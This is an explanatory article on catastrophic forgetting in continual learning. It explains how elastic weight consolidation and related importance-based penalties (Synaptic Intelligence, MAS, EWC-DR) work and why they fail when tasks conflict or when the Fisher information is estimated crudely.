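# Elastic weight consolidation and related penalties in continual learning, and why they fail when tasks demand different outputs for the same inputs

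## Sequential training and the ways tasks can differ

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. When a neural network trained on one task is then trained on another, its performance on the first usually collapses. Researchers have called this effect catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, since the end of the 1980s. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the best-known countermeasures, which slows learning on the parameters that mattered for old tasks. EWC and related methods keep a network's parameters close to values that worked for the old tasks, which helps only if some nearby values also work for the new task. For some pairs of tasks, no parameter values work for both, because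 the tasks require different outputs for the same input.

### How new training overwrites old

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It computes an output from an input, such as a probability for each of the ten digits from an image. A loss function measures how far these outputs are from the correct ones on a set of training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each of which moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a task by its training examples, which follow a joint probability distribution of inputs and labels. A task's map is the relation from inputs to correct outputs that the model is supposed to learn.

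Once task A's data are gone, the loss measures error only on task B, so training takes steps that reduce this error even when they increase the error on A. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and task A requires the output 1 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Task B then requires the output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training drives w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The model now outputs 0.5 for task A's input instead of 1.

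Yet w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 solves both tasks exactly. This setting is the joint optimum, the parameters that minimise the summed loss of all tasks. Training on both examples at once would have found it, but sequential training missed it because many settings solve task A and nothing steered the model towards the one that also solves task B.

French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes learning as a move from a point in weight space that fits the old patterns to a point that fits the new ones. Forgetting is catastrophic when the new point is useless for the old patterns, which can happen even after a small move. French attributes the problem to all patterns sharing one set of weights, which also lets networks generalise.

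How much a network forgets depends partly on how the experimenter divides the data into tasks. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted smoothly, then divided the same drift into more or fewer tasks while keeping the compute budget constant. With more tasks, the network forgot more of the stretches that least resembled the final task and retained more of the stretches that resembled it, even those from much earlier.

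### Forgetting, intransigence and the remedies

Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task k. Wang and colleagues measure the two ways of failing as follows:

- Forgetting of task j after task k is the best value that a(i, j) reached at any earlier stage i, minus a(k, j).
- Intransigence on task k is the accuracy on that task of a reference model that trained on all tasks so far together, minus a(k, k).

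If a network scores 97% on task A and falls to 60% after training on task B, its forgetting is 37 points. If it reaches only 80% on B, where a jointly trained model reaches 96%, its intransigence is 16 points. Some authors measure forgetting from the score directly after learning a task rather than from the best past score. The two baselines differ only if later training temporarily improved accuracy on the old task. Freezing every parameter brings forgetting to zero but leaves the network unable to learn anything new, so a low forgetting score means little without the new task's score.

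Three families of remedies matter here. Penalties add a term to the new task's loss that grows as the parameters move away from their old values. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training data. Methods with task-specific parameters reserve part of the network for each task or, in the extreme case, give each task its own network.

### Input shift and concept shift

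The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y is the product of P(x), the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input. Either can change from one task to the next. The standard illustrations use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

In Permuted MNIST, each task applies its own fixed shuffle of pixel positions to every image and leaves the labels unchanged. This is input shift. For example, a shuffled image of a three looks like speckle but is still labeled "three". The network has a lot to learn in each new task, but the new images don't conflict with what it learned before because they never occurred in the earlier task. A single function can therefore classify the images from both tasks.

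In concept shift, called "concept drift" in much of the literature on data streams, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) swaps the labels of two digits, so that every image of a zero is labelled "nine" and vice versa. *NeuMoSync* (2026) includes a harsher test that gives all images of a class the same new label in each task. In Random Label MNIST, every image gets a fresh random label, so on average only one image in ten keeps its old one. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) and *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) both classify Permuted MNIST as input shift and the random-label tests as concept shift.

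*NeuMoSync* describes the consistent relabelling of classes as a mild form of shift. That is fair if the network only has to learn the current task, because each class keeps the same members and only its label changes. But the shift is far from mild if the network must also retain the old labels, because the old and new labels are incompatible for every class whose label changed.

Two maps conflict, in the sense this subject needs, when they require different outputs for the same input and nothing in the input shows which of them applies. Both halves of the definition matter. Conflict can also be partial, as in the swap of zeros and nines, where the other eight digits keep their labels and the two maps agree on all of them. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, draw nearly the same line under other names. They speak of "virtual drift"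 when new inputs arrive and every past input keeps its classification, and of "real drift" when the same input may get a different classification than before. A single change in the data can contain some of each. (Earlier authors used "virtual drift" in several senses, so the term needs checking wherever it turns up.)

When tasks assign different labels to the same inputs, forgetting and intransigence become unreliable measures of failure. A network that learns the new labels for zeros and nines must lose the old ones, so a high forgetting score is not evidence against the training method. Intransigence can be negative, because the jointly trained reference model cannot satisfy both sets of labels either, and a network that overwrites the old task may outperform it on the new one. If the old rule is obsolete, as when a user's tastes have changed, Man and colleagues consider forgetting desirable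 and necessary. If both rules remain in force on different occasions, the network needs a context signal, which is information beyond the input that identifies the rule to apply.

### The three settings

Continual learning experiments differ in whether they supply such a signal. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by the form of the function the model has to learn. The example in its supplement has two tasks, first telling cats from chickens and then telling dogs from ducks.

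| Setting | What the model maps to what | Question at test time | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | input and task label to answer | Cat or chicken, for a picture from the first task; dog or duck, for one from the second | multi-head |
| Domain-incremental | input to answer | "Is it a mammal or a bird?" | single-head |
| Class-incremental | input to task and answer together | "Is it a cat, a chicken, a dog or a duck?" | single-head |

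A multi-head network has a separate output layer for each task and uses the task label to select one. A single-head network has one output layer for all tasks. In the domain-incremental setting, tasks reuse the same output units, so cats and dogs share a unit. In the class-incremental setting, each class has its own unit.

In the task-incremental setting, the mappings from inputs to outputs cannot conflict between tasks, because the task label is part of the input. The same picture with two different task labels counts as two different inputs, so one output head can classify it as "zero" and another as "nine". This holds only if the task label is also available at test time, since otherwise the input does not determine which answer to give.

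Standard class-incremental experiments also contain no conflict, because each new task introduces new classes and each image belongs to exactly one class. Conflict would arise only if an old image reappeared with a different class label.

In the remaining setting, domain-incremental learning, tasks share their outputs and no signal identifies the current task. This setup could include tasks that require different outputs for the same inputs, but the usual definition excludes them. Van de Ven and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, let the input distribution change while the problem stays the same. Shuffled-label tasks are therefore hard to classify when a single-head network isn't told which task it is on. Each task on its own looks domain-incremental, but no single function from images to labels fits them all. Cossu and colleagues observe that continual-learning research rarely studies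 such task sequences and typically assumes that earlier knowledge stays valid.

Joint training offers a practical check. On Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, van de Ven and colleagues measured these final accuracies, averaged over the five tasks:

| Setting | Plain sequential training | EWC | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
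| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 63.0% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 20.6% | 98.2% |

Severe forgetting under a penalty does not prove that the tasks' maps conflict. Joint training scores almost perfectly on all five tasks in every setting, so some choice of parameters works for all of them and the maps do not conflict. Yet EWC gains only three points over plain training in the domain-incremental setting, where guessing between two outputs would give about 50%. In the class-incremental setting it ends near 20%, which is what a network would score if it got only the last pair of digits right.

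### The A-B, A-C experiments

The same confusion is possible with one of the experiments that made catastrophic forgetting known. Its design came from research on human memory. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn an A-B list of eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". The same people then learned an A-C list, which paired the old syllables with new adjectives. By the time they were more than 90% correct on the second list, their recall of the first had dropped to around 50%.

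McCloskey and Cohen studied the question in neural networks in 1989, starting with arithmetic. As French recounts, they trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it knew them all, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Within five trials of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. After ten trials it was 1%, and by 15 the network answered none of the old sums correctly. The two sets never require different answers for the same input, because the only sums they share, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, have the same answer in both.

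They then trained a network on the two word lists, which paired "dax" with different adjectives. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993), which repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, explains that the input also included units for the list context, so "dax" on list 1 and "dax" on list 2 were different inputs. When training alternated between the lists, the network reached 100% on both. When it learned them in sequence, even a little training on the second list erased nearly all it had learned of the first, and "dax" with the cue for list 1 produced the second list's adjective.

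So McCloskey and Cohen's maps did not conflict. A joint optimum existed and the network had the signal it needed, but sequential training still destroyed the first list. According to McLaren, the network had tied its response partly to the syllable, and learning list 2 meant suppressing any response the syllable produced. For a solution to survive, the network must respond only when the syllable and list cue occur together. If x₁ stands for "dax", x₂ for the list 1 cue and the output for "regal", the two-weight model fails in much the same way. Task A puts half of the response on the syllable, and task B removes that half.

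French's discussion of animals includes a case closer to a true conflict. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Only the timing of the food changed, and the rats took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to leave it, with no sign that the earlier learning helped. French considers complete overwriting a reasonable interpretation. Other rats first learned both durations together, with food coming sometimes at 8 seconds and sometimes at 40. Those rats adjusted quickly when the food later came at only one of the two times and then switched to the other.

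## How elastic weight consolidation works

In the two-weight example above, training on task B undid half of the solution to task A because task A's loss was no longer in the objective. EWC adds back an approximation of that loss, in the form of a penalty that grows with the square of each parameter's distance from its value after task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this penalty to a set of springs that hold the parameters near the old solution, hence the word "elastic". A spring is stiffer if its parameter matters more to task A. Both the quadratic form and the stiffness of each spring follow from Bayes' rule and a few approximations.

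### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Many loss functions are negative log probabilities, which fall as the correct labels become more probable. Minimizing such a loss means looking for the parameters θ that make the data most probable. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every possible θ instead of choosing a single best value. This distribution is called the prior before the data arrive and the posterior afterwards.

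Suppose task A's data D_A come first and task B's data D_B second, and that the two are independent once θ is known. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The left-hand side rates each θ by the data of both tasks, so its maximum is the joint optimum, apart from the influence of the original prior. On the right, log p(D_B | θ) is task B's loss with the sign reversed. The second term is the posterior from task A, which now serves as the prior for task B. The last term does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. (Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the original paper has log p(D_B) here, a mistake with no effect on the method.)

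The derivation is exact up to this point, so a learner that kept the whole posterior could delete task A's data and still find the joint optimum. But nobody can compute or store the exact posterior over a large network's parameters, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old solution, a method called the Laplace approximation.

Training on task A ends at the anchor θ*_A, where −log p(θ | D_A) has a local minimum. The slope is zero there, so the first term of a Taylor expansion that depends on θ is the quadratic one:

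−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A)

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives at the anchor, which measures how sharply the function curves in each direction. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian, here with mean θ*_A and precision (inverse covariance) H. High precision means that task A's data constrain a parameter tightly.

Second derivatives are expensive to compute in a large network. The Fisher information F needs only first derivatives and, near a minimum, approximates the same curvature. Huszár gives the relation as H ≈ N_A F plus a contribution from the original prior, where N_A is the number of examples in task A, provided that the network predicts task A almost perfectly. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines the entry for parameter i as

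F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² at θ = θ*_A

The average runs over task A's inputs x and, for each input, over labels y drawn from the trained network's own predictions. F_i is large if a small change in θ_i would noticeably change the predicted probabilities, and zero if it would not change them at all. F_i is never negative because it is an average of squares, so moving a parameter away from its anchor never lowers the penalty.

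The full matrix F has one entry for every pair of parameters. One of the networks in the 2017 experiments had about 478,000 parameters, which would make some 229 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter, and sets the rest to zero. It also leaves out the original prior and replaces N_A with an adjustable constant λ. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

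The constant λ sets how much task A counts relative to task B. Taken literally, the derivation sets λ to N_A if L_B is a sum over task B's examples, or to N_A divided by N_B if L_B is an average, but in practice researchers tune it. One reason, according to Huszár, is that the Laplace approximation tends to understate the uncertainty about the parameters when data are finite.

Huszár describes the penalty as a quadratic approximation of task A's loss that is accurate near the anchor, so minimising L(θ) approximates training on both tasks at once. The approximation gets worse as training on task B moves the parameters further from the anchor, and it omits any information in the discarded entries of F.

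### The procedure

For two tasks, the method runs as follows.

1. Train the network on task A in the usual way and save the final parameters as the anchor.
2. While task A's data are still available, run the trained network on them, or on a sample of them, and compute F_i for every parameter.
3. Keep the anchor and the importances F_i, and discard task A's data.
4. Train on task B from the anchor with the loss L(θ). At each step the penalty adds λF_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i) to the gradient for parameter i, which pulls the parameter back in proportion to its importance and its distance from the anchor.
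5. After task B, compute importances on task B's data, add them to the stored information and discard those data too.

During step 4 the computer stores three numbers per parameter: its current value, its anchor and its importance. This storage does not depend on how many examples task A had. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the running time grows in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of training examples. The procedure requires a known boundary between tasks, because it must compute the importances before the old data disappear.

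Steps 2 and 5 can be implemented in different ways. The original paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, as van de Ven notes, and published code computes it in several ways. From the third task onwards, implementations can also use either a separate penalty for each old task or a single combined one.

### Two small examples

For example, the model y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ might learn two tasks in sequence. In task A, x₁ is either 1 or −1, x₂ is always 0, and the correct output is x₁. In task B, x₁ is always 0, x₂ is either 1 or −1, and the correct output is −x₂. The tasks share no inputs, so they can't require different outputs for the same input, and the weights (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, −1) solve both. If training on task A starts from (0, 0), it raises θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ at 0, because a weight whose input is zero receives no gradient. The anchor is therefore (1, 0).

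To compute the Fisher information, we treat the model's output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. The derivative of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ_i is the difference between y and the model's output, multiplied by x_i. If the labels come from the model's own distribution, the squared difference averages 1, so F_i is the average of x_i². On task A's inputs, F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0.

Many implementations use the observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that this version gives very little weight to examples the model already fits well. In this example, the model fits the data perfectly and every gap is zero, so F₁ would also be zero and the penalty would not protect task A.

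Task B's loss, half the squared error, is ½(θ₂ + 1)². EWC adds (λ/2)(θ₁ − 1)², which does not involve θ₂. For any positive λ, the sum has its minimum at (1, −1), where the model solves both tasks.

A uniform penalty, which gives every parameter an importance of 1, also adds (λ/2)θ₂². The minimum then lies at θ₂ = −1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, training stops at θ₂ = −0.5, and the model outputs −0.5 for the input (0, 1) instead of −1. Penalizing changes to θ₂ does not improve performance on task A, because the model's outputs on that task do not depend on θ₂.

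Plain gradient descent would also reach (1, −1) here, because task B never moves θ₁. The example shows how a penalty that ignores importance causes intransigence, but it poses no danger of forgetting. The earlier example does. There, task A requires the output 1 for the input (1, 1), task B requires 0 for (1, 0), and the anchor is (0.5, 0.5). Both weights affect task A's output equally, so F₁ = F₂ = 1 and EWC's penalty is identical to the uniform one. The full Fisher matrix also has off-diagonal entries of 1. They reflect the fact that raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves task A's output unchanged. With λ = 1, the results are:

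| Penalty during task B | Final weights | Output on task A (correct: 1) | Output on task B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| EWC, diagonal Fisher | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Full Fisher matrix | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

EWC halves the error on task A but adds as much error to task B as it removes. Changing λ would only change how the total error of 0.5 is split between them. Yet the tasks are compatible, and using the full matrix would reach the joint optimum. So the diagonal approximation alone can cause both forgetting and intransigence, even in a two-parameter linear model.

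### The permuted-MNIST experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tried EWC on image classification with Permuted MNIST, the shuffled-pixel tasks described above. According to Farquhar and Gal (2018) in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced these tasks in 2013 to test whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reattach to new pixel positions, and found evidence that they do not.

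In the first experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three permutations in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared three ways of training it:

- With plain gradient descent, the error on the first permutation rose steeply as soon as training on the second began, and rose further with more training and more tasks.
- With a uniform quadratic penalty (L2), the network forgot the first permutation much less but could not learn the second properly.
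- With EWC, it learned the new permutations and kept the old ones.

This follows the same pattern as the first small example, except that forgetting also occurs. The uniform penalty protects all weights equally and leaves little capacity for the new task.

The second experiment used longer sequences and compared EWC with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Earlier work with dropout had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues strengthened this baseline by trying 50 random combinations of settings, with hidden layers of 400 to 2,000 units. They also stopped training on a task when the validation error over all permutations so far kept rising, and went back to the best weights found. This rule requires held-out images from old tasks, which a strict continual learner would no longer have. Even with this help, dropout did not scale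 to more tasks, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly as the sequence lengthened.

In a third experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether the network used separate weights for each task or shared them. They computed the Fisher matrix for each of two tasks, scaled both so that their diagonal entries sum to 1, and measured their overlap. For diagonal matrices, the overlap is the square root of the product of the two tasks' F_i values, summed over all parameters. It is 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 if the importances are proportional. In the first small example, where task A depends only on θ₁ and task B only on θ₂, the overlap is 0.

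Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested a network with six hidden layers of 100 units. When they shuffled only an 8 by 8 square of pixels in the middle of the image, the two tasks relied on similar weights in every layer. When they shuffled 26 by 26 of the 28 by 28 pixels, the overlap was small in the early layers and larger near the output. They attribute this to the permutation making the inputs very different while the class labels stay the same. The early layers have to process new pixel patterns, but the later layers can still map the result to the same ten digits.

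Permuted MNIST is a case of input shift, so it cannot test how EWC handles conflicting maps, where a new task gives old inputs new labels. Good results on it show only that EWC can help a network learn new inputs without much damage to its performance on old ones.

Even among compatible tasks, Permuted MNIST seems to suit EWC unusually well. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, trained networks on three sequences of 20 tasks each. In Rotated MNIST, every task turns the digits by its own fixed angle. Split CIFAR-100 divides a collection of small colour photographs into groups of five classes. The average accuracies over all tasks at the end were:

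| Benchmark | Plain sequential training | EWC | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 44.4% | 70.7% | 89.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 46.3% | 48.5% | 89.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4% | 42.7% | 68.8% |

EWC closes more than half of the gap between plain sequential training and joint training on Permuted MNIST, but gains only about two points over plain training on the other two benchmarks. Joint training does as well on rotated digits as on permuted ones, so conflict between the tasks' input-output mappings can explain little of the difference in EWC's benefit.

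Farquhar and Gal offer a more likely explanation. Images under a new permutation are practically unrecognisable to the network, so its predictions start out uncertain. In most real applications, new inputs resemble old ones, and the network's predictions start out confident and wrong. Farquhar and Gal therefore call Permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case scenario". They write that, for a Mars rover, a new permutation would correspond to randomly rewiring every sensor rather than driving onto new terrain.

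### The assumption of a nearby solution

EWC can succeed only if some solution to task B lies in the region around the anchor where task A's loss stays low. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue, without proof, that because many parameter settings perform equally well on a task, "over-parameterization makes it likely that there is a solution for task B" close to the one for task A. Aich (2021), in the tutorial *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, draws each task's good solutions as an ellipse and explicitly assumes that all the ellipses overlap.

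"Close" here has to mean that the parameters have not moved in directions that raise task A's loss, because ordinary distance is a poor measure of forgetting. In the second small example, the joint optimum (0, 1) is 0.71 away from the anchor, while (0, 0.5), which forgets half of task A, is only 0.5 away. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed the same in real networks. After five tasks, the sequentially trained parameters were nearer to the first task's solution than the jointly trained ones, yet performed far worse on that task.

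Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested the assumption. They trained a network on one task, then continued training from the resulting parameters twice, once on the second task alone and once on both tasks together. The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the first solution to the joint one, but rose along the line to the sequential one. For sequences of up to 50 permuted-MNIST tasks, joint solutions therefore existed in the region where a quadratic approximation of the first task's loss holds. This supports the idea behind EWC, though not its estimate of the curvature.

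The experiment also showed two limits. With longer training, the first task's loss was nearly flat at the start even in the direction of the sequential solution, and rose only further out, where the quadratic approximation no longer held. When Mirzadeh and colleagues destroyed the structure the tasks shared, such as common image features or consistent labelling, they could no longer find a joint solution connected to the first task's solution by a straight low-loss path.

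For linear models, the over-parameterisation argument can be made exact. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) studies two tasks with the same labels, where the second task's inputs are a random rotation of the first's. If the first task's examples span d independent directions, they constrain the parameters in those directions, and the rotated examples constrain them in another d. With at least 2d parameters, some setting almost certainly satisfies both sets of constraints, though this argument depends on the second task having new inputs.

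Training may not find a joint solution even when one exists. Goldfarb and colleagues analysed sequential training with no penalty, where a fraction α of the input dimensions rotates between tasks. When the model has far more parameters than the data require, the worst-case expected forgetting is α²(1 − α)² on a normalised scale. This is largest when half the dimensions rotate and falls to zero when all of them do. Full pixel permutation corresponds to rotating all the dimensions, so a large enough linear model would hardly forget on such tasks even without EWC.

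Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, prove a related bound for fully rotated tasks. It shows that forgetting, as a share of what the model had learned, shrinks towards zero as the number of parameters grows. However, the constants are so large that the bound guarantees the model keeps anything only when it has more than 6,000 parameters per training example. The theory helps explain why size helps on permutation tasks, but it does not predict how much a network of ordinary size will forget.

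A network can also run out of spare capacity. In a test in the journal version of the original paper, a linear network with 1,000 weights memorised random patterns, each with a random binary answer. Kirkpatrick and colleagues counted a pattern as retained while its signal stood out sufficiently from the noise left by later patterns. Near the network's capacity, EWC retained more patterns than plain gradient descent. Beyond capacity it retained fewer, because the importance values add up, so weights can only become more constrained. Kirkpatrick and colleagues warn that a saturated network may lose all its old memories and be unable to store new ones. They saw no such collapse in their image and game experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity.

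## How parameter importance is estimated and accumulated

Different ways of computing the Fisher information give quite different importance values. Two well-known methods related to EWC keep the quadratic penalty but measure importance differently. After several tasks, each of these methods also needs a rule for combining the importance values from earlier tasks.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

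Write g_i(x, y) for the derivative of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to parameter i at the anchor. F_i is then the average of g_i² over the old inputs and the network's own predicted labels. In practice, as van de Ven found, implementations compute or replace this average in five ways:

- **Exact:** for every old input, compute g_i² for each possible label and weight it by the label's predicted probability. This takes one gradient per class for each example.
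- **Exact on a subset:** do the same for a random sample of the old inputs, such as 500.
- **Sampled labels:** draw one label per input from the network's predictions. The result is right on average but noisier.
- **Observed labels:** use only the correct label from the training data. This version is known as the empirical Fisher.
- **Batched:** add up the observed-label gradients of a whole batch of examples, then square the sum.

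Suppose a network applies the logistic function to a single score to choose between two labels, and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that score, g, is 0.01 for the correct label and −0.99 for the wrong one. Averaging g² over both labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives the exact value, 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099. Using only the observed label gives 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. At a probability of 0.999 it is 999 times smaller, so no single λ can correct for the difference across examples.

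Van de Ven reports that Chaudhry and colleagues defended using observed labels by arguing that a well-trained network's predictions approach the true labels, so the two versions should behave alike. In this example, the two versions give widely different values even though the predictions are nearly perfect, because the improbable wrong label contributes almost all of the exact value.

Batching adds a different error, because the program sums the gradients of the examples in a batch before squaring them. Two examples with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 should contribute 0.09 each, but they contribute nothing when summed first. At a minimum of the old loss, the gradients of all examples sum to zero, so a single batch containing the whole dataset would give every parameter an importance of zero. Van de Ven suspects that programmers adopted batching for convenience, since PyTorch returns gradients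 already summed over a batch. The continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL both use batching, which probably makes it the most common version in published results.

Van de Ven compared the five versions on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small colour photographs into five pairs. Each task had its own output head, and each version its own best λ. The accuracies are averages over 30 runs:

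| Fisher computation | Split MNIST | Training time | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.1% | 121 s | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.9% | 58 s | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | 99.1% | 101 s | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Observed labels | 99.1% | 100 s | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched, 128 per batch | 99.1% | 58 s | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.4% | 53 s | 69.5% | 627 s |

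On Split MNIST, the versions differ mainly in which λ works. The batched version needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a researcher who copies λ from another paper may apply a much stronger or weaker penalty than intended. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact computation leads by about 1 to 1.5 points, with standard errors around 0.7 points. This lead is much less certain than the gain of about 14 points that every version achieves over no penalty. Van de Ven advises researchers with little computing time to use fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

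### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures importance during training rather than afterwards, by crediting each parameter with its share of the fall in the loss. If a training step changes parameter k by a small amount δ_k, and the loss has gradient g_k in that direction, the step changes the loss by about the sum of g_k δ_k over all parameters. SI keeps a running total for each parameter:

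ω_k = −Σ g_k δ_k, summed over the training steps of one task

At the end of the task it divides the total by the square of Δ_k, the net distance the parameter has moved, and adds the result to those of earlier tasks:

Ω_k = Σ ω_k / (Δ_k² + ξ), summed over all tasks so far

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. The penalty for the next task is c Σ_k Ω_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)², where θ̃_k is the parameter's value after the latest task and c sets the overall strength.

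A one-parameter example shows why the method divides by the squared distance. If the loss is ½h(θ − θ*)², moving a distance Δ to the minimum lowers it by ½hΔ². Dividing by Δ² leaves ½h, so with c = 1 the penalty is identical to the old loss. For several parameters, Zenke and colleagues show that the method recovers the curvature, up to a constant factor, if the Hessian is diagonal or if one averages over random starting points. Their justification covers two tasks, and they rely on experiments for longer sequences. In practice, c usually has to be below 1 because noise in small-batch gradients inflates ω_k.

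SI needs no separate pass over the old data, but its importance estimates depend on where training started. In the earlier model y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, task A moves θ₁ from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss by ½, so Ω₁ is ½ if ξ is negligible. If θ₁ had started at 1, it would not have moved and would have received no protection, although task A depends on it just as much. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) raises this objection for networks that start from pretrained weights, as most practical vision systems do.

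Their own method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), ignores the loss and asks how strongly the network's outputs react to each parameter. With f(x; θ) for the vector of outputs, the importance is

Ω_k = average over inputs x of |∂‖f(x; θ)‖² / ∂θ_k|

The penalty is again a weighted sum of squared distances from the latest parameters. With the squared length of the output vector, each input needs only one gradient computation instead of one per output. The formula doesn't use labels, so it also works on unlabelled inputs gathered after deployment. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always records under the same conditions. Importances computed on its images would let the network forget how to handle other conditions.

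However, the derivative of the output vector's squared length is zero wherever the output is zero, so a regression task whose correct output is 0 would get no protection once the network had learned it perfectly. The measure also misses changes to the output vector that preserve its length.

*Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2022) gives theoretical and empirical evidence that EWC, SI and MAS are closely related despite their different starting points.

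### Confident predictions and vanishing importance

The observed-label Fisher fails most clearly when the network has learned its task well. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, explain the problem using a classifier's last layer, which computes a score, or logit, z_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p_k. The gradient of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, these differences are close to zero, so the weights that produced the answer get importances close to zero. The exact Fisher also shrinks, but more slowly. If the wrong classes have a total probability of ε, the exact Fisher is roughly proportional to ε and the observed-label Fisher to ε².

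MAS avoids this problem, but Liu and Chang find the opposite fault, which they call redundant protection. In MAS, the importance of a class's weights grows with the absolute value of its logit. The weights of a class with a strongly negative logit are therefore heavily protected, although the class's probability is practically zero and would remain so even if those weights changed considerably.

To avoid the tiny gradients that confident, correct predictions produce, EWC-DR reverses the sign of every logit while computing importance. The correct class then gets a probability near zero, which makes its gradient large. For example, with ten classes, a logit of 8 for the correct one and 0 for the rest, the squared difference between the correct class's predicted probability and its target rises from about 0.000009 to 0.9999. After the reversal, the squared difference for each wrong class is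 only 0.012.

The reversed probabilities must still sum to 1, so the wrong classes now share nearly all of the probability. If one of them had a logit of −8, it would have more than 99% of that probability and receive almost the same importance as the correct class. EWC-DR would then give the redundant protection that Liu and Chang criticise in MAS, though they regard such dominance by one class as rare.

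Liu and Chang tested the method on a pretrained vision-language model that learned four tasks in sequence. Immediately after each task, the accuracies of EWC and EWC-DR were within 0.2 points of each other. After the fourth task they differed considerably:

| Task, in training order | EWC, just after learning | EWC, at the end | EWC-DR, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQAv2) | 67.9% | 18.7% | 33.6% |
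| Statements about pairs of photographs (NLVR2) | 72.9% | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| Whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE) | 74.6% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Visual commonsense questions (VCR) | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.4% |

EWC-DR thus reduced forgetting without making the network worse at new tasks, though the network still lost half its accuracy on the first task. Liu and Chang report even larger gains in class-incremental image classification. A weak baseline may account for part of these gains, because they built the experiments on PyCIL, whose version of EWC squares the total gradient of each batch.

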